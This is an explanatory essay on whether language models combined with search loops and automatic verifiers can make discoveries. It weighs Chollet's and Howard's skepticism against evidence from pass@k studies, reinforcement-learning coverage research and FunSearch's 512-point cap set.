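# Language models combined with search and automated verifiers as engines of discovery

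## The skeptic's argument and the parts of a discovery system

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Since about 2023, researchers have combined these models with two older kinds of software, a search procedure and an automatic checker, to work on open problems in mathematics and computer science. The model writes candidate programs or proofs, the checker tests them, and the search procedure returns the better ones to the model for another round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known examples. These systems have found previously unknown algorithms, mathematical objects and theorems.

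Those results seem to conflict with the view, held by several well-known researchers, that language models only apply methods found in their training text and so cannot find anything really new. The two may still be compatible, depending on exactly what the view denies and whether it is about the model or the whole system.

### Sampling and checking

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text.

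Predicting the next word can produce something interesting, though the task sounds dull. Jeremy Howard, whose ULMFiT was among the first language models of this general-purpose kind, explained why in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), an interview with the podcast host Tim Scarfe. To continue a sentence about a bill that the US president vetoed in 1956, a model needs the president's name, but also something like the idea of a president, which in turn depends on the ideas of leaders, groups and people. Howard expected that a model would have to learn a hierarchy of such abstractions to predict well.

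Because a language model samples its output at random, it can give many different answers to the same hard question. A correct one may turn up once in ten samples or once in ten million.

If only one in ten million answers is correct, the correct one is useful only if something can pick it out. A verifier is any automatic check that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate without relying on the model's own judgment. A program evaluator is a verifier that runs a candidate program and gives its output a numerical score. A proof checker, such as the software Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

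Verifiers are useful because many problems are much harder to solve than to check. Suppose we want to pick as many whole numbers from 1 to 20 as possible so that no three are evenly spaced, as 3, 7 and 11 are. There are 1,048,576 ways to choose, and no obvious formula for the best one. To check that the set 1, 2, 6, 7, 9, 14, 15, 18, 20 works, one can take each of its 36 pairs and confirm that the number halfway between them is not in the set, which is easy to do by hand. If the numbers run up to 100, there are more than 10^30 possible choices, but checking a good set still takes only a few hundred pairs.

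Mathematicians call an explicit object like this set a construction. It shows that nine numbers are possible, but not whether ten are, which is a separate and usually harder question. Many problems have no quick check. For example, no program can determine in a second that a drug works or that a theory of history is right.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models cannot plan or verify their own work by themselves, so the checker has to be separate from the model. They also argue that the models are valuable as broad, approximate sources of knowledge, provided that external verifiers test their output. Despite their skepticism, they recommend something very close to a discovery system.

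### One candidate's route through the system

A discovery system has three parts: a proposer (the language model), a verifier, and a search loop. In each cycle of the loop, the model proposes candidates, the verifier checks them, and the system keeps the best ones as the basis for the next proposals. The number puzzle is small enough that we can follow one candidate through a full cycle.

Suppose the prompt asks for a program that picks a large set of numbers from 1 to 20 with no evenly spaced triple. The proposer samples the most familiar method, which goes up from 1 and takes every number that does not complete such a triple. The evaluator runs this program, gets 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14, confirms that the set is legal, and returns a score of eight. The search loop stores the program with its score, then puts it into the next prompt and asks for a better one. The proposer samples several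 variants. One crashes. Another returns ten numbers, but the evaluator rejects it because they include 4, 8 and 12. A third keeps the old rule but skips 4 and 5. It returns the set of nine given above, and the next prompt builds on this program. A loop that keeps a population of programs, and makes new ones by altering or combining those that score well, is an evolutionary search.

This example yields no new mathematics, since a laptop can try all of the million or so sets and confirm that nine is the maximum. But the division of labor is the same in serious cases. The model only had to write the variant that leaves out 4 and 5 at a tolerable rate, without having to predict that it would help, because the score showed that it was an improvement.

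### The argument

The skeptic's argument is a composite. Different people hold different pieces of it, and some of them reject the other pieces. Put together it runs:

1. A language model reasons only by applying and combining procedures present in its training data. (A procedure is a general method for reaching an answer, such as a formula, an algorithm or a proof technique, as opposed to a stored answer.)
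2. Applying known procedures yields only what those procedures already reach.
3. So a language model cannot discover anything.
4. So the dangers that would need discovery are limited.

A model that fits premise 1 is procedure-bound. The skeptic's limit is the claim that such a model cannot produce results beyond what its training data contains.

The fullest statement of premise 1 comes from François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. In the chapter *Future of AI* of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a model as a collection of millions of small text-processing programs, memorized in training and retrieved when a prompt requires them. He calls the model "helpless" when it faces something with no direct equivalent in its training data. A forum post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*,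 reproduces his favorite illustration. A pupil who has memorized the steps for solving ax + b = c can solve any equation of that form. Chollet still counts this as retrieval, because the pupil is recalling a template, much as a weaker pupil recalls an answer. He would count it as the valuable kind of reasoning if the pupil worked out those steps knowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

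Kambhampati reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his slides for the machine learning conference ICML, he describes everything a model writes as a completion from the same distribution as its training text, and adds that clever prompting does not change this. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues also provide direct evidence for part of premise 1. They traced models' answers to simple mathematical questions back to influential training documents and found that the models drew on procedures rather than stored answers.

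Howard relies most on premise 2. He says models cannot extrapolate outside the training distribution, the whole range of text they learned from. He compares them to a curve fitted to a cloud of points, which behaves well among the points but veers off wildly beyond them. His best example is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Anthropic had its model Claude write one in the programming language Rust, and Howard regards this as translation because the training data contained existing compilers many times over. He supports this with an observation from Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, that Claude's compiler repeats a design choice that Lattner now considers a mistake and that nobody else makes.

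Scarfe objected that the compiler had been built in a loop. A set of tests ran on every change and served as a critic, much as an evaluator does in AlphaEvolve. Howard answered that Claude hardly needed the tests, since software that passes them already existed. He made a similar argument about the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI had recently helped to solve. Mathematicians had told him that the solutions combine closely related things people had already figured out. Howard admits he knows less about mathematics than computing, and he made the remark in about March 2026. AI's record in mathematics has grown a good deal since then.

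More important than the examples, he concedes that the training distribution is so large, and can be interpolated in so many ways, that "we don't really know yet" where the limits are. Premise 2 needs those limits to be fairly tight. But known procedures can in principle reach a vast range of results. Every formal proof applies a short list of known rules of logic, and mathematics still contains discoveries. The premise therefore supports the skeptic's argument only if it is a claim about what a model can reach in practice, which is an empirical question.

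A commenter on the forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* raised the same weakness in another way, asking what falls outside the distribution if it includes everything anyone has written and whatever can come from recombining it at any level of abstraction. One can always say after a failure that the model had left the distribution, but that explains nothing unless someone could have predicted the failure. Another commenter doubted that people are so different, arguing that most hard problems are solved when somebody combines three to five existing ideas. In this view, that is why several groups so often solve an old problem at nearly the same time, soon after the last missing idea appears.

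The best-known version of premise 3 is a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked a scientist why models that have practically all human knowledge memorized had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see that a cure follows. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the passage in full. Gwern discussed the same puzzle in *AI Daydreaming* and added that tens of millions of people had by then used chatbots seriously.

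Patel's question reflects the record as of February 2025, and there have been discoveries since. It is still a good question, partly because it also poses a problem for Howard's view. Linking two known causes of one symptom is recombination, which Howard says models do well. If they weren't doing even that, the training distribution can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps nobody had asked them to, as the blogger who wrote the Marginal Revolution post had once quipped, though by 2025 he was less sure. Or perhaps the models had produced such connections among thousands of worthless ones, and there was no way to tell them apart.

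Fewer people defend premise 4 in this exact form. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the leading laboratories, but he bases this on the claim that scaling up language models will not produce superintelligence, which is broader than premise 1. Howard does not make the inference at all. He says everyone is guessing about how powerful AI will become, so he does not argue that it will stay weak. Instead, he has argued against concentrating control of AI in a few hands even if it becomes extremely powerful.

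### Three readings of the limit

Unlike most skeptics, Chollet has said in advance what evidence would count against his view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asked for a critical mass of cases in which a model meets a task that is truly novel relative to its training data and adapts on the fly. His ARC-AGI-3 test, a set of small video games without instructions, is meant to supply such tasks. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* (Fast Company Middle East, March 2026), he said models were lost in these games because they rely on memorization and had never seen anything like them.

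Six months later ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the test's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. With a different setup, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, the same model at the same effort setting scored 98.6 percent. On 96 percent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. This is serious evidence against the claim that models cannot adapt to unfamiliar tasks. However, the model was the same in both runs, and about 36 points came from what the surrounding software let it keep. In both runs it could also try moves and see the results. It is therefore unclear how much of the adapting the model did by itself. A claim that "the model" has some limit is ambiguous in the same way, and could mean at least three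 things.

The narrowest version of the argument is that a single answer, sampled once, will not go beyond what the training data contains. Howard, who works on research software, sees a model go from very clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day, as soon as the work leaves familiar ground. Failures like these are evidence about a model's typical output, but only weak evidence about its rare output, because a person in conversation gives up after seeing a handful of samples.

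A stronger claim is that the limit applies to everything the model could produce in many attempts. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at one in a thousand, a single attempt almost always fails, a thousand attempts succeed about 63 percent of the time, and ten thousand almost always succeed. Taken literally, the stronger claim is false if sampling leaves every token some small probability, because any text would then appear eventually, including the proof of any provable theorem. But blind draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would hit one particular program of 100 tokens only about once in 10^470 tries. Training on known procedures would have to raise the odds of an unknown result enough to find it within a realistic computing budget, and testing whether it does requires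 experiments with very many samples.

The boldest claim applies the limit to the whole system of model, search loop and verifier. Independent attempts all start from the same prompt, whereas a loop builds later attempts on earlier results. In the number puzzle, the second round began from a program that had already scored eight, and that score was a fact about a new object, which the training data might not have contained. A model that would almost never write the best program from scratch might still reach it through ten small improvements, each fairly likely. So even a clear failure over many independent attempts would not show what the system can do. A discovery by the system also does not show that the model could have made it alone, or how much of the credit belongs to the model rather than to the search or to the people who wrote the evaluator.

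Skeptics differ on whether the limits they see in models also apply to the systems built around them. Chollet explicitly exempts the system. In the same forum post, he says that models cannot synthesize new programs on their own but can serve inside "a program search process capable of this kind of reasoning". In a January 2025 comment preserved on Willison's weblog, he wrote that passing the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test shows that "your system" has more than memorized skill. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise limit their denial to models by themselves. Howard, in his reply about the compiler's tests, comes closest to extending the limit to the loop, at least when the goal is something that already exists.

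Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, sees a different limit. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive and said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities are. He suspected that it would do best in verifiable domains and struggle with open-ended, real-world tasks. If he is right, the supply of good verifiers limits a discovery system at least as much as the training data does. For example, the problem about evenly spaced numbers has a perfect verifier, whereas testing Patel's medical cure would take at least as long as a clinical trial.

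## What a model trained on known procedures can propose

Evidence supports premise 1 of the skeptic's argument, that language models reason by applying procedures from their training data, but that evidence comes from very simple tasks. A model that reasons only this way could still write things nobody has written before. Whether it does so often enough to be useful depends on probabilities that researchers can measure.

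### Tracing an answer back to its documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that made a model more likely to give the answers it gave. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if developers added one document to the training data and retrained the model. Retraining for every document would require far too much computation, so the method approximates the effect by comparing the directions in which training on the document and training on the answer would each move the parameters.

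The team scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions for each model. A typical factual question was how tall the tallest mountain is. The reasoning questions were school mathematics. The smaller model did arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both computed the slope of a line through two points.

If the models were recalling stored answers, those answers should appear in the most influential documents. The researchers found answers in the top 500 documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though the sample contained many of the missing answers. Intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions appeared in documents that had little influence.

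Documents that demonstrate a method, such as a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line, ranked high instead. Pages that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. When two questions differed only in their numbers, the influence scores of all 5 million documents correlated at about 0.9. Ruis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.2 between a slope question and a similar-looking question that needed no calculation, and an average of 0.06 or less between pairs of factual questions. Formatting explains some of the high correlations, since two questions on the same task with different layouts correlated at only 0.55.

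Ruis had expected to find the models recalling answers, which makes the result more convincing, but it covers only simple arithmetic. The team examined only a sample of the training data and did not study the later fine-tuning stage. They concede that the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely for subtracting and multiplying small numbers. They also don't claim that models never retrieve answers.

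Ruis and colleagues saw no evidence that documents about one type of reasoning helped with another, even for tasks as close as linear equations and slopes. This is the finding most useful to a skeptic, since procedures that don't carry over between similar school exercises seem unlikely to carry over between fields of mathematics. But I would give it limited weight, because the average correlation was only 0.16 even among the linear-equation questions, so the method had little chance of detecting a weaker link to a different task.

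*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) later tested transfer by having models write simple programs in two obscure languages, with the full rules and worked examples in the prompt. In one of the languages, which has only eight commands, OpenAI's GPT-4o printed a two-letter word correctly at most 13 percent of the time and never copied a five-character string. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reward-based training in reasoning, succeeded 71 percent of the time on the first task and 95 percent on the second. But no model sorted five items more than 1 percent of the time, although all of them could sort in Python.

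Those models date from 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores do show that a model can know a procedure in one setting and fail to use it in another. They are also weak evidence that reward-based training helps, since o1 differed from the other models in more than its training.

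### What a short list of procedures can reach

Suppose premise 1 is true without exception. If a model knows m procedures and an answer applies d of them in a row, there are m choices at each step and m^d possible sequences. With 1,000 procedures and ten steps, there are 10^30 possible sequences.

Most of these sequences are useless or redundant, because the output of one procedure often doesn't fit the input of the next, and many sequences end in the same result. But even if only one in a trillion did something sensible and distinct, 10^18 would remain. Training sets contain roughly 10^13 tokens, so nearly all of the sensible combinations would be absent from the training data.

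The eight-command language is an even better example. As Han and colleagues note, it can express any algorithm that Python can, given enough time and memory. Its eight commands are therefore enough for every algorithm anyone will ever discover, so although Premise 2 is true of them, it doesn't rule out any algorithm. The whole difficulty is putting the commands in the right order. A program of 100 commands is one of about 2 × 10^90 possibilities. The models in the experiment were given all eight commands and still could not sort five items.

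A model can in principle sample any text, so its practical limit is how probable a correct answer is. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct answers are so unlikely that no realistic number of samples would find them.

The number of attempts a model needs to find a solution depends heavily on the probability it gives each step. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct choices in a row. If the model makes each one with probability 0.9, it finds the whole solution about once in eight attempts. At 0.5 it needs about a million attempts, and at 0.25 about a trillion. The model can find a solution it never saw in training if it has learned to treat each step as a fairly natural continuation of the last. But a single step that the model rates at one in a billion would put the solution out of reach, however easy the other 19 are. This may be the best version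 of the view, held by Howard and others, that models can find new results made of natural steps but will miss those that need one very strange step.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is one in a million, a million attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. When p is one in a trillion, that chance falls to about one in a million.

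Researchers usually average pass@k over a set of problems to get the model's coverage, the share of problems for which it produces at least one correct answer in k attempts. A problem that looks unsolvable in such a test may be one the model solves only rarely. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, all of 1,024 attempts will fail about nine times out of ten.

### Does training on verified successes widen coverage?

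Developers can also use a verifier to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples a group of answers to a problem, and a verifier scores each answer 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. The most common version is GRPO. Methods of this kind produced much of the improvement in mathematics and programming from late 2024 onward.

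This matters for the skeptic's limit because here the model learns from its own output rather than from human text. If the training makes new problems solvable, a model can get beyond its original data without a search loop around it. But the original data still limits what it can solve if the training only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second possibility. They compared base models with versions given this training, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva,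 a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

In one run, training raised the model's single-attempt success rate on its training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share of those problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily. On AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics contest, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

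Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their most direct evidence is thin because it comes from only two contest problems. They measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions to these problems, and the solutions were among its most likely outputs. Their sampling settings may also have led them to understate what either model could reach. At each step, the software sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability, so a solution that needed any other token could not appear in any number of attempts.

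Wu and colleagues then compared models question by question, which shows gains and losses that don't show up in an average. One model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning designed to keep it exploring. It solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. The models had between about a thousand and 16,384 attempts at each question.

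Losses exceeded gains in all eight main comparisons, though the imbalance was small for the largest models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23, out of almost 3,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The base models also already solved most of the questions, which left few to gain.

Whether researchers say that training creates new abilities ("expansion") or rearranges old ones ("sharpening") depends partly on how many samples they could draw. If every text has some probability from the start, all training rearranges probabilities, and the base model would eventually find anything the trained model finds. Coverage at k attempts mostly shows whether a problem's success probability is above or below about 1/k.

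Sharpening can also be very valuable. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that training raised single-attempt success from 12 to 96 percent. The model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts both before and after training, so this counts as no expansion in what it could solve. If training raised the chance of solving an open problem from one in a million to one in a thousand per attempt, it would cut the expected number of attempts by a factor of a thousand.

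### Lucky guesses

At large values of k, guessing can also produce correct answers. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random each time has about a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that writes muddled reasoning and a plausible number will do better than that. Since the usual check covers only the final number, some of the base models' catching up at large k may be guesswork.

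Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an extreme case. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, it solved all of them. They propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure:

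pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

For k = 1, the weights are equal, so a problem the model always solves counts for more than one it rarely solves. As k grows, the weight shifts toward τ = 0. At k = 256, the weighted average success rate is 1/257, so the measure barely distinguishes a problem the model solves half the time from one it always solves.

On harder versions of five mathematical tasks, the base model solved 14.9 percent of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1 percent in at least four-fifths. After training with GRPO, these figures rose to 22.7 and 12.0 percent. The best training method in the study, which restrains updates that would make the model's output less varied, reached 33.6 and 23.3 percent.

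This is a good reason to distrust pass@k as a measure of reasoning, but it is a weaker objection when the goal is discovery. Someone who wants a dependable assistant cares about high values of τ, but a search with a sound verifier can use a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The rare success still has to be more than a lucky guess, and whether it is depends on the task. A working 50-line program is far harder to guess than a number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover on programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, so those successes are less likely to be lucky guesses.

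Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, addressed the guessing problem with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with verifiable rewards. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training had covered only mathematics with whole-number answers.

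They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 30 percent, and the model reasons soundly in a fifth of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.42. Sound attempts score 0.48 above it on average and flawed ones 0.12 below, so training favors sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This works only if the model already reasons soundly in some attempts. Lucky guesses are still rewarded, and in the team's training run, many correct answers to easy problems still came from flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

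The study's weak point is how it graded solutions. There were too many to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used another language model, with 8 billion parameters. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases themselves, but its grades could still be biased toward the tidy, explicit style that reinforcement learning tends to produce.

Yue and colleagues had checked reasoning by hand and got a different result. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5 percent of the time. They found one for five of six AIME problems, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. Guesswork probably explains part of the crossover on contest mathematics, but not all of it.

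### Why coverage shrinks, and how training can widen it

The losses arise because GRPO often samples only about eight answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Every answer in those groups scores zero, so none is above average and the problem contributes nothing to training. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct solutions disappear in this way before training can reinforce them.

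Zhou tested a simple remedy that samples eight answers from the original model before training on each problem. If none is correct, the method skips the usual update and keeps the model close to its original behavior on that problem. Over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, it beat both ordinary GRPO and the base model, with one attempt per problem and with 256. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics tests, one of which is nearly saturated.

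By the same arithmetic, ordinary training makes almost no progress on a very hard problem. If p is one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts contains a success. The model then has almost nothing to learn from, unless the verifier also gives credit for partial progress, as it does in some systems that train the model during a search.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, used a different training method. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters, score each copy with the verifier, and move the parameters toward the copies that did well. This alters the model, whereas the evolutionary search described earlier alters candidate programs. On average, the method improved on the base models at 1, 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO gained more at one attempt, but in the easier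 of two training settings it fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Thirty-two attempts are too few to test for very rare solutions, but the result suggests that much of the narrowing comes from GRPO rather than from learning with a verifier in general.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first sampled each problem up to 256 times to find the limit of the model's ability. Then they picked 20 problems near that limit, trained the model on a teacher model's solutions, and continued with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Models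 trained with the new method solved the test problem in 226 of the 538 cases where the base model had failed, but failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Modified training" means Zhou's remedy in the first two rows and the curriculum in the others.

| Model and test | Attempts | Base model | Ordinary training | Modified training | Source |
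|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 29.0 | Zhou |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 | Zhou |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | Cai and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 256 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 | Cai and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 1 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 15.4 | Cai and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 256 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 | Cai and colleagues |

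Some of the curriculum study's baselines look suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 16.7 percent in 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length or a formatting problem could cause that, so part of the improvement may come from the model overcoming that problem. The scores also count only final answers, so they include lucky guesses.

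A fair objection is that the curriculum brings in outside knowledge, since the teacher's solutions are new training data. The same is true of other methods that widen coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's long solutions solved more problems than its base model at every budget. Wu and colleagues compared training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and problems for both. At 256 attempts, training on worked solutions maintained or raised coverage on all six tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four.

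But the only outside knowledge in the curriculum was solutions to about 60 problems per model, and the gains appeared on different problems. The models must have learned something general from those solutions, which fits Ruis and colleagues' account of procedures. Zhou's remedy and evolution strategies also raised coverage above the base model's without any outside solutions, though only by a few points.

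Training can therefore extend a model beyond the base model's coverage, although the most common training method tends not to. It is uncertain how far this applies to discovery, because the largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters and every problem already had a known answer.

A discovery system can also avoid the tradeoff by sampling from both the base model and the trained one. In the comparison with 48 gains and 175 losses, the trained model solved 2,436 questions and the base model 2,563. Together they solved 2,611. With a reliable verifier, the only drawback of using both is the extra sampling.

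## How the search loop builds on partial successes

A search loop can find programs that a model would almost never write in one attempt, because it keeps each program that is slightly better than the others and has the model modify it.

FunSearch is the simplest of the well-known systems that work this way. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem, an open question in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging).

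### The cap set problem

In the cap set problem, a point is a string of n digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line, and so do 01, 11 and 21. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. It resembles the puzzle about evenly spaced numbers, since three points form a line exactly when they are evenly spaced in arithmetic that wraps around after 2. When n is 4, the problem is equivalent to finding the most cards from the game SET that can be laid out without a matching triple, which is 20.

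A simple greedy program goes through the points in numerical order and keeps each one unless it completes a line with two points already kept. It ends with the 2^n points made only of 0s and 1s. No three of these form a line, because a position where all three digits differ would need a 2. The program skips any point that contains a 2, because that point completes a line with two points already kept, the one with all its 2s changed to 0s and the one with all its 2s changed to 1s. For instance, 0212 is on a line with 0010 and 0111.

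The table compares this method with the best results before FunSearch and with FunSearch's own, which come from conference slides by Google DeepMind.

| Dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy program, numerical order | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Best known before FunSearch | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

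The greedy program finds an optimal set in dimension 2 and a set one point short of optimal in dimension 3, but in dimension 8 its set is barely half the size of the old record. Checking every subset in dimension 8 is infeasible because the 6,561 points have about 10^1,975 subsets.

The only problem is the order in which the greedy program considers the points. If it considered the 496 points of the old record first, it would take all of them. One can therefore search for a good order instead of a good set, and a short function that gives each point a priority specifies an order compactly.

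### One cycle of FunSearch

The user supplies an evaluator and a skeleton, the part of the program that stays fixed. For cap sets, the skeleton is the greedy method modified to take points in order of priority, and the evaluator returns the size of the resulting set. The model writes only the priority function. Fawzi (2026), who co-developed the system, notes in the lecture slides *FunSearch* that this guarantees that any set the program returns is a valid cap set. A bad priority function can still crash or produce a small set.

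The first priority function returns 0 for every point. Since the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, this seed program scores 256 in dimension 8.

To build a prompt, the software draws two earlier functions from its database. It lists the lower-scoring one as `priority_v0` and the other as `priority_v1`, then adds the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, for the model to complete. Because the versions are in order of score, a good completion is a function that scores higher than both. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one, and that more than two added little. They used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code, and did no extra training on cap sets.

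Evaluators then run the new function, with limits of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory for cap sets. They discard any function that exceeds the limits or fails. The rest go into the database with their scores. A typical setup runs 15 copies of the model and about 150 evaluators in parallel, and the published results took on the order of a million samples.

The database has ten separate populations, or islands. The system adds each new program to its parents' island, so ten searches run side by side. To end searches that have got stuck, every four hours the system empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

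Within an island, the software groups programs that have identical scores on every input. It picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 0.1, falls gradually, and resets after every 30,000 programs. If s is simply the size of the cap set, the software is at least e^10 (about 22,000) times less likely to pick a group that scores one point lower than another. So each island builds almost entirely on its best programs, and most of the variety has to come from having several islands. Within the chosen group, the software is more likely to pick shorter programs.

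### What the evolved function does

Only 4 of 140 runs in dimension 8 found a set of 512 points. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* explains this set, and the researchers worked out the explanation partly by reading the evolved code.

With the eight positions numbered from 0 to 7, the function's priorities depend heavily on whether the digit at position 1 equals the one at 7, whether 2 matches 6, and whether 3 matches 5. The researchers call each match a reflection. Using these priorities, the greedy skeleton first selects 128 points, which turn out to be all those with no 0 and at least two reflections. The point 12112112 has three reflections, so it is selected. Changing its last digit to 1 leaves two, so the new point is selected too. Also changing the next-to-last digit to 2 leaves only one, so that point is not selected.

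The next 256 points have exactly four nonzero digits, and the last 128 have five. In both groups, every point has at most one reflection, and the zeros appear only in certain combinations of positions.

All 256 points without a 0 would also form a cap set, for the same reason as the points without a 2. The evolved order leaves out half of them, which makes room for 384 others. That trade would be hard to find by adding one point at a time, because it requires giving up points before gaining any.

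The construction resembles one that mathematicians already knew, the Hill cap, which is the optimal set of 112 points in dimension 6. The model could have drawn on it, but the skeleton and the prompt contained nothing about combining smaller cap sets, and the previous record in dimension 8 was 496 points. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author, commented on Google DeepMind's slides that "this idea of classifying by number of reflections is novel".

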